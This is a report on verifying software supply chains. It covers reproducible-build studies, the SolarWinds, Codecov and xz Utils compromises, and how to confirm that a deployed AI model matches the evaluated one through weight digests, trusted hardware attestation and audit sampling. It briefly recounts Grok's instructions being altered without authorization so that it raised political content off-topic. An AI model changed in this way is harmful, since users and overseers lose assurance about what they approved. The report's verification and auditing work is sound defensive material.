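npm and Cargo have high rates because their packaging tools write fixed values where others write the current time. Fixing one shared tool can therefore make thousands of packages reproducible. But Benedetti and colleagues compared two builds of their own, so the 100% does not show that the npm packages people download match their public source. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, a message to Debian's developers, similarly distinguishes a stress test from an attempt to reproduce what Debian ships. Users need the second kind of test to know whether someone can reproduce the programs they run.

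Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages can't enter the next release's testing area if nobody can reproduce them, and that packages already there must not become less reproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. Levsen's reproducibility rate for security updates to the current release was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages failed.

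Many attempts to rebuild Python packages fail before producing anything to compare, so a failed rebuild is weak evidence of tampering. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases, excluding those with components built for a specific type of machine. The tool macaron rebuilt 68% of them, and oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5%. In about 42% of its failures, macaron could not identify the source repository.

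Dietrich and White also built a program, daleq4py, that ignores differences its rules classify as harmless. Where the sources matched, it classified 60.2% of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent to the published package. This saves an auditor from investigating thousands of timestamps, but the auditor has to trust the rules, as with any canonical form.

Even when the repository is known, the source commit can be hard to identify. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which version tags failed to identify the source commit for 15%. Matching file contents reduced the number of commits left to examine from over 10.3 million to under 65,000. The billing company can avoid this search by recording the source commit at build time.

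It should also rebuild soon after release. The same report covers a study of F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% passed both steps. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A company that may need to audit an old release should keep copies of the outside libraries and build tools along with its own source.

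### What a shared source or tool can hide

If two rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same compromised program. Muto and Suzaki, whose work the June report also describes, point out that rebuilding can't by itself confirm that a build used the intended tools and inputs. They propose recording which files the build actually reads, in a form that outsiders can verify. This record would reveal an unexpected input, but not a harmful file that the company had wrongly approved.

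Several rebuilders are more useful the less they share. SLSA notes that a rebuilder with its own infrastructure would not have used the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack, so its result would have differed from the published one. A demonstration for Debian installs a package only if enough rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. A company that requires two confirmations should check that the two rebuilders don't run the same build image under the same administrator.

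### SolarWinds, Codecov and xz Utils

At SolarWinds, the finished program differed from its source code. SolarWinds found that attackers had injected code into builds of its Orion network-management software, first as a test in October 2019 and then in versions released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 of them.

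One of those customers, the security company FireEye, found the code. In November 2020 it noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that investigators had exhausted almost every other lead when they took the Orion software apart and discovered the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, about nine months after the first harmful release. SolarWinds released repaired versions. It also began building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials, and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to make the same change in all three.

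At Codecov, the change came later, after the script was published but before customers downloaded it. An attacker altered the upload script in the storage from which Codecov served it, so that it collected passwords and keys from customers' build systems. The changes began on January 31, 2021, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency. They went unnoticed for 60 days.

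Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) credits the discovery to a customer who computed the script's digest and saw that it differed from the one on GitHub. Customers could always have made this comparison, but Codecov had not fully documented how. Codecov removed the change, replaced its keys, set up alerts for any change to the script, and released a new, signed uploader. Customers also had to replace any keys the script had exposed.

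The 2024 xz Utils case is harder because the files carried a genuine signature from someone entitled to sign them. xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Larhzu, explains in *xz backdoor* (2024) that a co-maintainer known as Jia Tan created and signed the two harmful releases. The repository held part of the harmful material, disguised as test files, but the code that activated it was only in the release archives. Many Linux distributions built from those archives, so reviewing the repository alone did not cover everything they were building.

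Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes a few oddities that led to the backdoor's discovery. Remote logins on Freund's test systems used too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also reported errors. Most distributions had not yet put the affected versions into their stable releases, and the project published a clean version in May.

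Ordinary rebuilding would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because xz builds reproducibly and every rebuilder starting from the same archive gets the same result. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) considers comparing each archive with its repository, but finds that the two often differ for good reasons, such as ready-made manual pages. Malka instead proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the finished programs, which harmless extras in the archive should not affect. The builds have to use the same conditions as the packages users receive, because harmful code may stay inactive under other conditions. This method would also miss an attack contained entirely in the repository, which source review would have to catch.

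Only the Codecov customer found the problem by comparing what arrived with what the publisher had listed. FireEye and Freund found theirs while investigating something else. Three famous cases can't show how often what runs differs from what was approved, and the cases nobody noticed are missing from the record.

### Whether the deployed AI model is the evaluated one

An evaluation of an AI model is a kind of approval, and the model that runs may later differ from the one evaluated. If the billing company hosts its agent's model itself, it can check for this by computing digests of the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In April 2025, an OpenSSF project released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool lists the digest of every file in the model and signs the list, so a replaced file no longer matches its listed digest.

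If a supplier hosts the model, the company sees only its answers. Testing those answers can reveal a large change, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests can't verify that the supplier is serving the expected version. Two versions could pass all the same tests and still answer other questions differently.

Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a user can check one remotely. The user sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with a digest of the code and configuration loaded at the start, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The user then compares the digest with the expected one. The random number prevents the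 supplier from reusing an old signed report.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into the protected area, run the tests there, and publish a signed result in a public registry. Users can later verify that they are using the tested model without seeing its weights. The tests may still be poor, and everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside protected areas, because memory is limited and processing is slower. Newer graphics processors have similar protection, so this may become more practical.

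Identical weights do not guarantee identical behavior. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorization. The company then published the instructions and added checks to stop employees from changing them without review. A digest of the weights would have matched the approved one throughout. Adding a new tool can also change what an agent does without changing its weights.

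Numerical precision is a less obvious cause. Computers round the results of their calculations, so even the order of an addition can matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A model performs billions of such operations, and a tiny difference can change which word it picks next, after which the rest of the answer may differ too. Suppliers often run models at lower precision to save memory, which can change the answers, as can different chips or software.

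Anthropic reported a fault of this kind in September 2025. Two parts of one calculation ran at different precisions on some of its machines, so Claude sometimes missed the most likely next word. This was one of three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. Anthropic switched to a more exact calculation.

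The approval record for an agent should therefore cover more than the model:

| Part | If the company hosts the model | If a supplier hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare the digests with the signed list | Rely on the supplier's word, or on trusted hardware if available |
| Instructions | Compare a digest of the full text | Check the company's own text; the supplier may add more |
| Tools | Compare the list, versions and permissions | The same, but the supplier may change built-in tools |
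| Precision and serving software | Compare the settings with those in the evaluation | Ask for notice of changes, and repeat a fixed set of tests |

### What 300 clean deployments show

A company with thousands of deployments may not be able to trace them all every month. Suppose it has 10,000 on its list, picks 300 at random, and finds no mismatch. If a share *p* of all deployments had mismatches, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

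(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A rate above 1% would have produced at least one mismatch in more than 95% of such samples. The rate may be zero, but the result is compatible with nearly 100 mismatches among the 10,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 deployments and finding no mismatches.

The bound also applies only to the list as a whole. If only 40 of the 10,000 deployments charge cards, there is a 30% chance that the sample contains none of them. The company should trace all 40 and sample the rest.

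The sample can't include deployments missing from the list. If a team had set up 500 unlisted servers by hand and none ran approved software, at least 4.8% of the true total of 10,500 would be mismatches, even if the sample contained none. A larger sample from the same list would not find them. The company has to look for missing deployments separately, for example by comparing the list with network records and bills.

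Timing causes a similar problem. If auditors always look at 9:00 on the first of the month, they will never see a program that runs only at night, whether or not someone planned it that way. Random, unannounced checks are better, but 30 independent checks would still have about a 28% chance of missing a program that runs for one hour a day. The audit should therefore also sample from the deployment system's log of past launches. Someone outside the deployment team should pick the sample after the launches.

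### Measures worth tracking

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a complete trace | Deployments with matching digests, provenance and a valid approval, divided by all known deployments | It leaves out anything missing from the list |
| Age of approvals at use | Time from each approval to the launch that relied on it | A typical value can hide a few very old approvals |
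| Exceptions granted | Launches allowed without the normal approval, and how many still await review | The number also falls when people stop recording them |
| Time to revoke | Time from discovering a faulty approval until nothing relies on it | Marking the record as revoked may leave the program running |

The company should report the age of the oldest approval used as well as the median age. If 99 launches used approvals that were an hour old and one used an approval that was 200 days old, the median would be one hour, but the rules and surroundings would have had the most time to change since the oldest approval.

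Time to revoke is the easiest measure to understate. If the company discovers the refund error at 9:00, revokes the approval at 9:20 and replaces the last affected program at 16:00, the time to revoke is seven hours. Codecov had so much trouble working out where each of its keys was used and how to revoke it that it built its own tracking tool. The billing company can find such gaps earlier by running a drill in which it picks an approval at random, pretends it was faulty, and times how long it takes to list every program, stored result and later approval that depends on it.
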